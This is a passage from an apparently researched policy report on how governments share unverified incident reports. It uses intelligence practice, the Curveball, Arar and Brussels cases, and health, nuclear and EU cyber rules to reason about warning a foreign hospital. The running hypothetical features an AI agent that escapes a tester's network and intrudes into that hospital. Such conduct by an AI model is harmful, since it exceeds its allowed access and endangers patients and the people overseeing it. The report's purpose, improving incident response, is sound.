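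This tells the hospital what to check without revealing the prompts, the model's reasoning or the technique the agent used. Removing much more would make it useless to the hospital. An intelligence officer might want to delete the address because it exposes the tester's network, but the hospital needs the address to find the connection.

Disguising a source can also hide that several reports have the same origin. The danger is greater when the recipient cannot question the source directly, as with Curveball, an informant handled by German intelligence, which passed his claims about Iraqi weapons to Washington. The sender can reduce the risk by giving the underlying source a fixed reference number, even if its identity stays secret. In the hospital case, the company and the partner agency would both cite the number of the same test run, and C's analysts would see that they had only one piece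 of evidence.

### Caveats and originator control

The FBI's *Intelligence Information Report Policy Implementation Guide* has a typical caveat in its front pages. It forbids outside agencies that receive the guide from sharing it or its contents without the FBI's written permission. When this restriction applies between countries, intelligence services call it the third-party rule. A country that receives a report may not pass it to a third country unless the country that supplied it agrees.

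Originators insist on control because a partner may reveal the source by accident, or treat a tentative suspicion as grounds for an arrest. Canadian police shared information about the engineer Maher Arar without proper caveats before the US sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. Originator control also makes services more willing to share, because they know they will have a say in how their reports are used.

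It can also stop a warning from reaching the people who need it. Suppose the company tells country B's intelligence service about the hospital, B tells A, and A wants to warn C. Under the US directive, agencies may leave information out of a tearline if it came from a foreign government that restricted its use, or from sensitive liaison sources, meaning contacts with foreign services. If A follows similar rules, it must either leave out what it learned from B or ask B for permission, which could delay the warning to the hospital if B's office is closed for the night.

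C's own intelligence service might then receive the report under a caveat that prevents it from calling the hospital. The sender could avoid this by attaching different conditions to different parts of the report. C could then give the hospital the address, the time and the advice to check its logs, but would have to ask before sharing the full log. Cyber defence teams use a simpler set of sharing labels for this purpose, the Traffic Light Protocol.

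US rules discourage originators from restricting everything, which is tempting because nobody gets into trouble for adding a caveat. An older version of ODNI's *ICD 710* requires originators to decide separately whether a report needs classification and whether it needs limits on sharing, and to choose the least restrictive option that applies in each case. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) likewise calls for tearlines to carry the lowest classification that still protects sources and methods. Under similar rules, a tester who wanted to restrict the hospital warning would at least have to name the harm that a phone call could cause.

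### Who approves the release

The tearline directive deals mainly with sharing inside the United States. When an agency requests a tearline for release to a foreign government, the request must also comply with a separate disclosure policy. The 24-hour limit applies only to urgent requests, which the directive defines as those concerning an imminent or immediate threat to US persons or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure. A threat to a hospital in another country would not meet that definition unless Americans were in danger there, though a separate US policy, the duty to warn, can apply to foreigners.

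If the originating agency refuses a request, it must give a reason. The requester can appeal to the head of that agency, and agency heads can take unresolved disputes to the Director of National Intelligence. This is a sensible check on overcautious officials, but it does not help a hospital that has nobody to file an appeal because it does not know it is at risk.

In the Netherlands, the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and the military one (MIVD) need permission from the responsible minister before they give a foreign service data that they have not evaluated. The minister can approve a single transfer or a series of similar ones for up to a year. The oversight committee, the CTIVD, must be told of the permission immediately. The CTIVD's *Over het verstrekken van ongeëvalueerde gegevens aan buitenlandse diensten* (2019) examines how this worked from May to December 2018, the first eight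 months under a new intelligence act passed in 2017.

An earlier review, CTIVD (2018), sets out what the AIVD needs besides permission before it gives a foreign service any data. It must have a detailed objective that falls within its legal tasks, reasonably expect the transfer to serve that objective, and be able to show why. Warning a hospital would easily pass this test. The service must also weigh the purpose against the harm to the people whose data it sends, so a large transfer of personal data needs a stronger reason than a small one.

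The Netherlands also has an emergency route. Article 64 of the 2017 Act lets a service give unevaluated data to a foreign service with which it has no established relationship, if there is an urgent and weighty reason. The CTIVD found no case of either service using it during those eight months, and every transfer went to a long-standing partner. This is reassuring for privacy, but it also means that the part of the law most relevant to an AI emergency was untested in that period.

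### One unverified report or a whole dataset?

The US directive and Dutch law use the word "unevaluated" differently. In the directive, it describes a threat report that nobody has properly assessed, and agencies must share some of these reports quickly. Dutch law uses it for data that a service has not examined closely enough to know what it is sharing. The Dutch safeguards address the risk that a service will give away private information about people it has never looked at.

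A report can fit one of these meanings but not another. Suppose the tester reads every line of the agent's log and then sends it to country C without knowing whether the hospital was real. The log is still a raw report, but it would probably count as evaluated under the Dutch definition. By contrast, a developer that copies thousands of agent transcripts to a foreign government without reading them may be quite sure that they are genuine but not know whose medical records they contain.

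Most of the transfers the CTIVD examined were of this bulk kind. It looked at 12 AIVD and 10 MIVD partnerships, each involving one or more transfers. Four permissions, each lasting a year, covered large volumes of data that went abroad almost every day. The services sent some of it over automatic or semi-automatic connections and some on USB sticks or hard drives. A minister can't be expected to read that much material, so the minister approves the arrangement instead of the contents.

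Under the committee's fairly demanding standard, data count as evaluated only if someone has examined the content closely enough to judge the risks of passing it on. Normally it is not enough that the service collected the data in a targeted way, that they came from a person it was investigating, or that it knows what type of technical data they are. By analogy, an AI tester would need to do more than identify a file as a command log from a suspicious run, because the agent may have copied patients' names into it.

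The results of automated searches are harder to classify. The MIVD had searched its data with selection terms supplied by foreign services and treated the results as evaluated. It therefore did not ask the minister for permission, and the CTIVD was not informed of the transfers. The CTIVD ruled that the MIVD had classified the data wrongly. OpenAI's review of its old test runs raises a similar question, because its own models do part of the searching. If a model flags a transcript and nobody reads it before it goes abroad, the company knows that the transcript matched its search but little else about what it is sending.

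Purely technical material may be an exception. Under the MIVD's policy, staff do not need ministerial permission for data that does not affect privacy or other fundamental rights. The CTIVD also accepted that a service can sometimes know enough about electronic intelligence, such as radar signals, without checking each item for relevance. A server address, a time and a model version would often count as technical material too, although an address can sometimes identify a person.

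Dutch practice in 2018 shows that intelligence services do not always ask for permission when a rule requires it. The AIVD sent some data to partners in three collaborations without permission. In four of the requests that the services did submit, they had not properly weighed risks identified in their own assessments of the partner. They should also have attached extra written conditions to several transfers. CTIVD (2018) had already found that the interior minister had delegated approval of some AIVD partnerships, including some with regular exchanges of unevaluated data. The defence minister had kept the power to approve the MIVD's partnerships.

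The digital rights network EDRi criticised the services for failing eight times in eight months to notify the CTIVD. The CTIVD describes the duty as one to report the minister's permission, while EDRi's *Casual attitude in intelligence sharing is troubling* appears to treat it as applying to every transfer. One permission can cover a year of almost daily transfers, so eight missed notices could involve far more than eight transfers.

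Dutch concern about these exchanges dates back to at least April 2014, when parliament debated interception by the US National Security Agency. According to CTIVD's *Review report 49*, a motion after that debate sought more transparency and safeguards for data exchanges with foreign services, and the committee then examined how the services were implementing an authorisation system. The legal basis is now in Articles 62, 64 and 89 of the 2017 Act, which CTIVD's *Toetsingskader* (2019) covers in detail. The Dutch government has since worked on a temporary act for investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes, and on a broader amendment of the 2017 Act. In July 2026 it told parliament that it would use the CTIVD's latest findings on bulk datasets in that revision (Dutch government, 2026).

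These rules apply to Dutch intelligence services, not to AI companies or safety institutes that contact a foreign hospital directly, though general privacy law may apply to them. A country that wants to regulate AI incident reports should therefore be careful about borrowing these rules. Requiring ministerial permission makes sense for a year of bulk transfers, where a few days' delay does little harm, but waiting for it could be disastrous when the report is a two-line warning about an attack still under way.

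### Sending the report and correcting it

The US directive also requires agency heads to tell the recipients of a tearline, in a timely manner, if they later change their assessment of the source's credibility or of the context. It contains no procedure for recalling a report, and a recall could not undo what the recipient had already done. If the hospital has disconnected its systems, the most useful correction is a phone call to say that it can reconnect them.

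To send a correction, the agency has to know who received the original report. Originator control helps because each recipient should ask before passing the report on, so the originator can keep a list. A tearline written for the broadest possible readership warns the most people but is the hardest to correct, because its recipients are much harder to trace. The sender should therefore give it a reference number and tell readers where updates will appear.

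Dutch services would have struggled to identify even the direct recipients. Neither had a complete overview of the unevaluated data it had sent abroad, and the CTIVD could not establish the total number of transfers. The services could generally find the ministers' permissions, but these did not show whether a transfer had taken place or how many had followed. An AI safety institute with similar records could discover that its monitoring tool had produced false alerts and not know which countries to tell.

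Before the 2017 Act came into force, the Dutch government told parliament that it would address the AIVD's structural failure to indicate how reliable its shared data were. Missing reliability labels make later corrections harder to understand. A partner learns little from being told that the sender now has less confidence in a source if it never knew how much confidence the sender had at the start.

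Some warnings also need an end date. When US agencies write tearlines for a national terrorism alert, they must include a recommended period for which the content applies, if they know it. The same rule would suit AI incidents, because an agent's server address may pass to an innocent customer within days, and a hospital that keeps blocking it could cut off a supplier for no reason.

### Which steps suit AI incidents

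Grading is also useful for reports of AI incidents, but it matters less when the recipient can check the claim. An intelligence service usually can't find out whether a secret meeting described by an informant took place, but a hospital warned of an attack can search its own records for an address given in the report. An anonymous F6 report with an exact address and time may therefore deserve a faster response than a B2 report that only mentions an attack somewhere in the country. A grading system for AI incidents should record what the recipient can check and roughly how long that would take, which the Admiralty Code does not cover.

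Hiding the source usually matters less for AI reports than for intelligence reports, since revealing that a monitoring system noticed unusual traffic doesn't put anyone's life at risk. The sender may still need to remove patients' data, trade secrets and instructions that would help someone repeat the attack. It should not remove the developer's name or the model version just to avoid embarrassment, because other countries may be running the same model.

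Originator control is the step most likely to cause trouble if governments copy it unchanged. An intelligence service normally reports on somebody else, but the originator of an AI incident report may be the developer whose agent did the damage, or the tester whose badly configured network let the agent out. A strict third-party rule would let that organisation decide which other governments and victims found out. It could reasonably control who sees the full transcripts and the method of attack, but not who learns that a particular hospital may be at risk.

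Ministers could adapt the Dutch year-long permission by approving in advance a short list of details that a tester may send to any country immediately, such as the affected organisation, the address, the time and the model version. Full logs and anything containing personal data would still need individual approval. Testers could then warn a foreign hospital at night without waiting for a minister's approval, and officials could decide the next morning whether to share the longer documents.

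Such a permission would still require a recipient abroad. Intelligence services send reports through partnerships built over years, to people whose job is to receive them. An AI agent can reach a country where the tester's government has no such partner. Even where it has one, the partner may be an intelligence service that is used to keeping secrets and has never dealt with, for example, a hospital's IT department.

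## What has gone wrong with raw reports between allies?

Even allies with long experience of sharing intelligence mishandle raw reports, and official inquiries have reconstructed three cases in detail. US agencies relied on an Iraqi informant whom only one American official had met. Canadian police gave American agencies false descriptions of an engineer, whom the United States later sent to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. Belgian police learned too late of a Turkish notice about a man who later bombed Brussels airport. The mistakes happened at different points between the sender and the person who acted on the report, so a rule that would have helped in one case could have made another worse.

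### Curveball

In early 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer known as Curveball was telling German intelligence that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories. A US presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, the WMD Commission, later investigated why American agencies had believed him. Its *Case Study* refers only to a "foreign service", which the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identifies as Germany's.

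The German service would not let Americans question Curveball, claiming that he refused to speak to them. It sent summaries of its interviews to the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the branch turned them into almost 100 reports for other US agencies. The branch did not try to establish who Curveball was. Its officials considered it a "conduit" and thought the analysts who read the reports should do the checking.

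Those analysts, at the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, could compare his story with satellite images and judge whether his designs would work, but they couldn't tell from their desks whether he had ever worked on such a programme. Several people doubted him, but their doubts had little effect.

| Date | The doubt | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A US Defense Department official met Curveball, who seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none | The official told CIA colleagues informally; supervisors got it in an email on 4 February 2003 |
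| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him | CIA weapons analysts heard about it, but analysts at other agencies did not |
| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the laboratories used | Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service believed much of his story but said he behaved in some ways like a fabricator | CIA analysts remained confident in him |
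| Autumn 2002 | A German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that Germany would deny saying so | The division chief says he told three CIA offices |
| January 2003 | The CIA's station in the country warned that nobody had been able to verify his claims | The warning reached CIA headquarters, but there is no evidence that it reached the Secretary of State |

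Meanwhile the official assessments became more certain. In December 2000 US analysts attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to a single source and warned that they could not confirm it. By October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the laboratory claim to multiple sources. It also called Curveball "credible". The word apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it as a judgement of the man, a confusion the Admiralty Code is meant to prevent.

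Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003, after spending days trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. The CIA division chief recalls telling the agency's deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator, but McLaughlin remembers no such conversation. The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but could not tell in how much detail. It noticed that the criticism became milder as people wrote it down and passed it up the hierarchy.

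After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. He was also out of Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and formally withdrew his reports in May, more than four years after the first one.

Germany's part in this is less clear. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five senior German intelligence officials say they warned the Americans that Curveball had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. That is hard to reconcile with his story about the accident. The interview transcripts might settle the matter, but the German service refused to give them to the CIA or to vouch for the information, according to the National Security Archive, a research group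 that publishes declassified documents. Yet in December 2002, despite the doubts its officials say they raised in private, the service agreed that the United States could use the information publicly as long as nobody exposed the source.

### How one claim comes to look like several

Circular reporting, in which copies of one claim pass for independent confirmation, can have a large effect even when each report is weak evidence.

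In the hospital case, suppose that country C's analysts start out thinking there is a 5% chance that an agent has entered the hospital's network. They then receive a report that is four times as likely to arrive if the agent got in as it is if the agent did not. Statisticians call this figure of 4 the likelihood ratio. To update the estimate, the analysts multiply the odds by it:

- A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19.
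- After one report the odds are 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.
- After another, independent report of the same strength they are 16 to 19, which is 16/35, or about 46%.

If the later report only repeats the earlier one, the correct estimate is still 17%. An analyst who doesn't notice the repetition will estimate 46%, and may advise the hospital to disconnect systems it should have left running.

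The same calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers. Suppose C's analysts wonder on 2,000 occasions whether there has been an intrusion, and on 100 of them there has. The source reports 80% of the real intrusions and sends a mistaken report on 20% of the other occasions.

| Reports received | Real intrusions | No intrusion | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
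| One | 80 | 380 | 17% |
| Two, from independent sources | 64 | 76 | 46% |
| Two, one a copy of the other | 80 | 380 | 17% |

A second source reduces the false cases from 380 to 76 only if it is independent of the first, because a copy repeats all of the first source's mistakes.

Analysts often won't know whether they have a copy. If they think the chances are even, they should expect 72 real cases and 228 false ones among those with two reports, so a case reported twice has a 24% chance of being real. This is well below the midpoint between 17% and 46%, because a false claim that turns up twice has most likely been copied. So even a moderate suspicion that two reports share an origin should cancel most of the apparent confirmation.

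In the Curveball case, the claims repeatedly looked better supported than they were, though nobody seems to have made a formal calculation of this kind. In its comments on the short intelligence articles the President received each morning, the WMD Commission observed that a steady stream of reports on one topic gives an impression of confirmation, even when they all come from one person.

The joint estimate's other human sources on mobile laboratories added little. Curveball supplied about 100 reports, and the others one each. One, also an asylum seeker, took back his story in October 2003. Another had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and the agency had already declared him a fabricator in May 2002. But it issued this notice separately and did not withdraw his original report. Analysts began using the report again in July, and it ended up in both the joint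 estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but didn't realise that it drew on that man's report. The DIA has since started attaching such notices electronically to the original reports.

Some of the technical evidence for Curveball's story was also weaker than it looked. A CIA memorandum from December 2002 listed, as a reason to believe him, that US contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had built or tested a replica and that the contractors had probably produced only drawings. In 2003, coalition forces found two suspicious trailers in Iraq. Shown photographs of them, Curveball said that some components resembled those he had described, but a source can't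 independently confirm his own story. Investigators later found that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger had a similar problem. US agencies already had reports of a deal when an Italian journalist gave documents about it to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. The CIA later concluded that the earlier reports had been based on the same forgeries, so the documents were not independent confirmation. The agency had left them unexamined for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it immediately recognised them as fakes. Among other errors, they gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday when it was a Friday, which, unlike Curveball's identity, an analyst could have checked with a calendar.

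### Maher Arar

Maher Arar, a telecommunications engineer with Canadian and Syrian citizenship, came to the attention of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in October 2001, when he met a man at an Ottawa café. The police were investigating the man for suspected links to al-Qaeda. The two talked for 20 minutes while walking in the rain. Arar had also named the man as an emergency contact on a rental application. Canada has never charged either of them with a crime. According to the Arar Commission's *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006), from a public inquiry led by the judge Dennis O'Connor, the police considered Arar a possible witness.

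But later that month, the police investigators asked US Customs to watch for Arar and his wife, and described the couple as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda. The Arar Commission found no basis for this description.

RCMP policy required officers to screen information for relevance, reliability and personal data before sharing it, and to attach written caveats. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, senior officers agreed with their American counterparts to share threat information faster, and passed the arrangement down by word of mouth. The investigators, most of whom had no experience of national security cases, understood that "caveats were down" and that they no longer had to screen anything. The senior officer who had met with the Americans said he had never intended this.

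In April 2002 the RCMP gave the Americans its entire investigative database on three CDs, without screening it or attaching caveats. No officer who testified could remember the force ever handing over a whole file like this. The CDs included the letter to US Customs, so the false description of Arar reached American agencies again. The Arar Commission pointed out that the agencies could have taken this as a sign that the police still stood by the description.

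There were also smaller mistakes. One report wrongly said that Arar had travelled from Quebec for the café meeting, which made the meeting seem more important than it was. On 26 September 2002 the FBI told the RCMP that American officials were about to question Arar at a New York airport. The investigators faxed back questions and the false claim that he had been near Washington on the day of the 2001 attacks. They also said that he had declined an interview and suddenly left Canada soon afterwards. In fact, Arar had agreed to an interview on certain conditions, and he left five months later.

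On 4 October the RCMP finally sent the Americans an accurate answer with a caveat, saying that it could not link Arar to al-Qaeda, but it did not withdraw its earlier statements. Three days later US immigration authorities declared him a member of al-Qaeda and ordered his removal. They flew him to Jordan, and he then spent almost a year in a Syrian prison.

The Arar Commission concluded that the United States had very likely relied on Canadian information, but found no evidence that Canadian officials had taken part in the decision to remove Arar or agreed to it. The Commission could not be certain, because the United States declined to give evidence and part of the removal order is secret.

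Caveats might have helped, since the Americans would have been expected to ask before using Canadian information to deport someone. But caveats are not legally enforceable, and a request for consent might have been as vague as the call an FBI agent made to the RCMP on 5 October. The agent asked whether Canada could charge Arar or refuse him entry, and the Canadian officer did not realise that the Americans were considering sending him to Syria. The lack of screening was probably the more serious failure, because screening would have removed most of the false statements before anyone could misuse them.

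Canadian officials also left an important label off information that came back to them. In November 2002 Canada's foreign ministry received a summary of a statement that Arar had made in Syrian custody. It passed the summary to the RCMP and the Canadian intelligence service without telling them that the statement was likely a product of torture, and some officials became more suspicious of Arar as a result. If the Americans had told the Syrians what the RCMP had written, the confession may have repeated Canada's own false claims. Neither American nor Syrian officials testified, so it is impossible to know.

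### What Canada changed

The Arar Commission strongly endorsed sharing information with American agencies. It considered it appropriate to tell them about a person of interest, provided the description was accurate, but warned that sharing irrelevant, unreliable or inaccurate information may be worse than sharing nothing.

The inquiry made 23 recommendations, and the RCMP noted in its response that not all of them concerned the police. One was that the RCMP should write guidelines for asking other countries to watch for people at their borders, and consider how those countries might use the request. According to JURIST's *Canada judge finds US Arar deportation ‘very likely’ prompted by false RCMP info* (2006), others covered information sharing by other agencies, dealings with countries with questionable human rights records, and training on racial, religious and ethnic profiling.

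An agency that shares a report can correct its own files but may be unable to make a partner do the same. Changing procedures in Canada could not undo what the Americans already believed about Arar. IRPP's *Arar* recounts that the United States refused to take him off its terrorist watch list despite repeated Canadian requests.

Canada put some of its safeguards into law in 2019. Under Justice Canada's *Avoiding Complicity in Mistreatment by Foreign Entities Act* (2019), the federal cabinet must give written directions to the heads of seven bodies, including the RCMP, the intelligence service, the border agency and the foreign ministry. The directions cover three situations:

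- giving a foreign entity information that would create a substantial risk of mistreatment
- asking a foreign entity for information when the request would create such a risk
- using information that a foreign entity probably obtained through mistreatment

The heads of these bodies must publish their directions and report on them to the responsible minister every year. Canada's national security review agency, NSIRA, says the main test is whether there is a substantial risk and, if so, whether officials can mitigate it. Departments have applied this test differently. NSIRA's *Review of departmental implementation of the Avoiding Complicity in Mistreatment*, which covers 2022, made five recommendations to standardise their procedures.

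The law addresses the worst consequence of the Arar case, but only part of the cause. Officials must now consider what a foreign government might do to someone. The investigators who made the CDs in 2002 did not know that the Americans sent people abroad for interrogation, so even under this duty they might have judged the risk to be low. The Act also contains no general duty to screen reports for accuracy or correct them later. Screening and correction still depend on agencies' own policies, and the RCMP already had a sensible screening policy in 2001.

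### Ibrahim El Bakraoui

Turkish police caught Ibrahim El Bakraoui near the Syrian border on 11 June 2015. He was a Belgian armed robber who had served less than half of a ten-year sentence and then broken his parole. On 14 July Turkey put him on a plane to Amsterdam. The Belgian embassy received notice that day, but its police liaison officer did not tell colleagues in Belgium until 20 July, according to the Belgian interior minister in SBS's *Belgian minister blames police for blunder* (2016). Dutch police let El Bakraoui go because nobody in Belgium had asked them to arrest him.

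The Netherlands had no more time to prepare than Belgium. The Dutch parliamentarian Omtzigt (2016) told the Council of Europe in *Written question No. 705 to the Committee of Ministers* that Turkey informed the Dutch by electronic message while the deportation was already under way. On 22 March 2016 El Bakraoui blew himself up at Brussels airport, in attacks that killed 32 people.

The two governments disagree about what was in the notice. Belgium's foreign minister told parliament that Turkey had given no reason for the deportation (Euronews, 2016). Turkey insisted that it had warned Belgium that El Bakraoui was a militant (Hürriyet Daily News, *Failure to stop ISIL attack rocks Belgium*, 2016). Both had an interest in blaming the other. But SBS also reported that Belgium replied at the time that he was a criminal, not a militant, and asked for more information. Belgium therefore seems to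 have known of the suspicion at some stage, whether or not the notice of 14 July mentioned it.

Belgium could have acted without resolving that question. It already wanted El Bakraoui for breaking his parole, as The Irish Times' *How Brussels bomber slipped past European intelligence* points out. The terrorism claim was hard to verify, but his name and flight were not, and they were enough for Belgium to ask the Dutch to hold him. An arrest could have returned him to prison with more than half of his sentence left to serve.

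However, Turkey held him for 33 days and then sent the notice on the day of the flight, so even a quick liaison officer would have had only hours to arrange an arrest. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported an allegation that he had bribed Turkish officials to send him to the Netherlands because he expected to be arrested in Belgium. If this is true, the people responsible for the warning may have had a reason to send it late.

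The interior minister told parliament that someone in the police had been "at the very least negligent", and Belgium decided to send another liaison officer to Turkey, according to VRT NWS's *Extra liaison officer to be sent to Turkey*. According to The Times of Israel's *Brussels attacks probe highlights intel sharing failures*, a parliamentary inquiry looked beyond the one officer and found that the authorities had failed to follow up on El Bakraoui and his brother Khalid, who bombed a metro station the same day. The inquiry also recommended liaison officers at more embassies.

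The inquiry's chairman says in The Brussels Times' *More cooperation key in investigation of terrorist attacks in Brussels* that the services worked hard but separately and missed opportunities. Nobody in the parliamentary debate claimed that the attacks could have been avoided. That caution is reasonable, since eight months passed between the flight and the bombing. But the case shows that a designated recipient abroad is not enough. The notice spent six days with an officer whose job included passing it on, four times as long as OpenAI's email sat in Services Australia's public inbox.

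### Would it have been better to send nothing?

Curveball and Arar might seem to justify banning governments from sharing reports before verifying them. The table compares the likely effect of such a ban with that of more limited remedies.

| Case | Likely effect of a ban on raw reports | More limited remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | US agencies would have lost their main source on mobile laboratories, who was lying | Question him directly, state that the claim rests on one unvetted source, withdraw discredited reports |
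| Arar | The police could not have sent the unscreened database or the false descriptions | Screen the files, attach caveats, explicitly withdraw earlier errors |
| El Bakraoui | Belgium might not have received even the late notice | Send it before the flight, forward it the same day, ask the Dutch to arrest him |

A ban on sharing unverified reports would have worked in the Curveball case, because Germany never managed to verify his claims. But nobody knew in 2000 that he was lying, and a true report about biological weapons would have been extremely valuable. The early US assessment handled the report reasonably by describing a single unconfirmed source. The later estimate was misleading because it concealed how much depended on one man and left out the problems with him as a source.

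Sharing information caused harm in the Arar case, and the RCMP should not have handed over the whole database. But a rule against sharing unverified claims would not have addressed the whole problem. The worst statement about Arar called him a suspect, though the investigators didn't believe he was one. They had described their own view wrongly, rather than passing on a suspicion they had yet to verify. They could have corrected this from their own files, along with the wrong dates for his departure and the interview request.

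A sender can therefore check its own records without waiting to resolve everything else. In the hospital case, the tester can look through a list of mock-up hospitals in a few minutes, and should do so first unless that would seriously delay the warning. It can't see the real hospital's servers, so it should leave those to country C. Names of individuals need more care. A log might identify the person who gave the agent its task, and a foreign police force could treat that person as a suspect. The hospital can look for a connection without knowing the name.

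A ban on raw reports would have been useless or harmful in the El Bakraoui case, where the report was true and arrived late. Silence and delay have done damage in other fields too, as after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Three disasters can't show how often raw reports do more good than harm, but in these cases sending too early was not the main danger.

In both the Curveball and Arar cases, the claims circulated in official documents while many of the doubts were only spoken. The German representative gave his warning over lunch. Some Canadian investigators testified that they had told the Americans in person that Arar was merely a person of interest, but the documents still called him a suspect. Officials who later read the files would have found the accusations without the doubts. The tester in country A could avoid this by putting the doubt about the mock-up in the same sentence as the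 warning, so that anyone who copies the warning is likely to copy the doubt too.

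## How do health, nuclear, cyber and food alerts treat unconfirmed reports?

In public health, nuclear safety, cybersecurity and food safety, governments have agreed on rules that require someone to send a warning, usually before anyone is sure what happened. Intelligence services, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves whether to pass a raw report to an ally. The health and nuclear rules apply across most of the world, while the cyber and food rules described here are the European Union's. The four sets of rules differ on who must report first and who checks the report.

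### Health: notifications, consultations and rumours

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. Article 6 obliges a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event on its territory that may amount to an international health emergency. Officials decide whether to notify WHO by answering four questions. Is the health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? The government must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes. Officials can answer all four questions without knowing which virus or poison caused the event.

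Countries must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. Under an annex, they are expected to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a government could notify WHO three days after the first alarming report and still be on time. OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach might not have broken a rule worded like this.

When officials know too little to answer the questions, under the Regulations they should still keep WHO informed and consult it about what to do. This used to be optional, but in June 2024 countries agreed to change "may" to "should", as the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows. WHO lists the amended text as current since 19 September 2025, although eleven countries, including Canada and the United States, initially rejected the amendments. Negotiators turned down a proposal for an "early action alert" for events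 that fall short of an emergency.

Under Article 9, WHO can use reports from sources such as the press or doctors without waiting for an official message, but before acting on them it must try to get the country concerned to verify them. It must tell governments where the information came from, unless it has a good reason to protect the source. Countries that find infected people or contaminated goods pointing to a health risk outside their own territory must also inform WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, and do not need the other country's consent.

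When WHO asks for verification under Article 10, the country has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and send whatever information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the risk. If the country refuses the offer, WHO should share what it knows with other governments when the danger is great enough. Before the amendments, this sharing was optional.

For COVID-19, this exchange took about two days instead of the 24 hours the rules allow. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January 2020, received some on 3 January, and informed all member governments on 5 January. People had already been falling ill for weeks, so quicker verification alone would not have saved much time. The 24-hour limit also applies only to how fast a country answers, and WHO could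 not easily tell how much the answer left out.

Asking the country first protects it from false rumours, but it also lets the government with the most to lose respond first. In the hospital case, the equivalent would be to ask the developer in country B, before warning country C, whether its agent had really broken in.

WHO also generally may not share with all governments what a country tells it in a notification or consultation until one of several conditions is met, such as WHO declaring an emergency, confirming international spread or finding that the country lacks the capacity to contain the outbreak. This resembles originator control, but governments have agreed on the exceptions in advance.

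### Nuclear: say what you know and what you assume

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet authorities did not warn other countries. On 28 April radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and staff at first suspected a leak there. The Soviet Union publicly admitted the accident that evening. By then, governments in the path of the fallout had lost more than two days to prepare.

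Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, a special conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It came into force on 27 October 1986, thirty days after three countries had agreed to be bound by it, according to the IAEA.

The treaty applies when an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The full text, which is in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), separates the warning into parts:

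- The country must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected of the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location.
- It must then promptly send the data available to it at that point, including the "assumed or established cause", the weather and the expected course of the release.
- It must supplement these data at appropriate intervals until the emergency ends, and respond promptly to affected countries' questions as far as is reasonably practicable.

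A country can meet the first of these duties with a message of two or three lines. It can also send its best guess about the cause without waiting for an investigation, if it labels it as a guess. The IAEA forwards the warning to other governments immediately, and the treaty does not require it to verify anything first. Each country must name a contact point that is available around the clock, and the agency keeps an up-to-date list of them. A warning is therefore much less likely to sit unread until the next working day, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

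The treaty also requires a government to report an accident at a private plant under its jurisdiction. On the same principle, country B would have to warn country C about an agent that a company in B had built, and country A about a test on its own network.

However, the country where the accident happened decides whether the release could matter to other countries, and the treaty requires notification "forthwith" without setting a deadline in hours. A government can also opt out of the treaty's binding procedures for settling disputes. A secretive government might still hesitate to report an accident, but Chernobyl suggests it would gain little, since neighbours can detect radiation with their own equipment.

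### Cyber: a warning within a day and an explanation within weeks

The European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2 (European Union, 2022), requires the organisation under attack to make the first report. Organisations that provide important services, which normally include large hospitals, must report an incident if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. They report to a national computer security incident response team or another competent authority.

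Suppose a hospital in an EU country becomes aware of a significant incident at 9 am on a Monday.

| Deadline | What the hospital sends |
|---|---|
| 9 am on Tuesday (24 hours) | An early warning, saying where applicable whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries could be affected |
| 9 am on Thursday (72 hours) | A fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact and, if available, technical traces of the intrusion |
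| On request | Updates on the situation |
| One month after the fuller notification | A final report with the likely root cause, the countermeasures and any cross-border impact |

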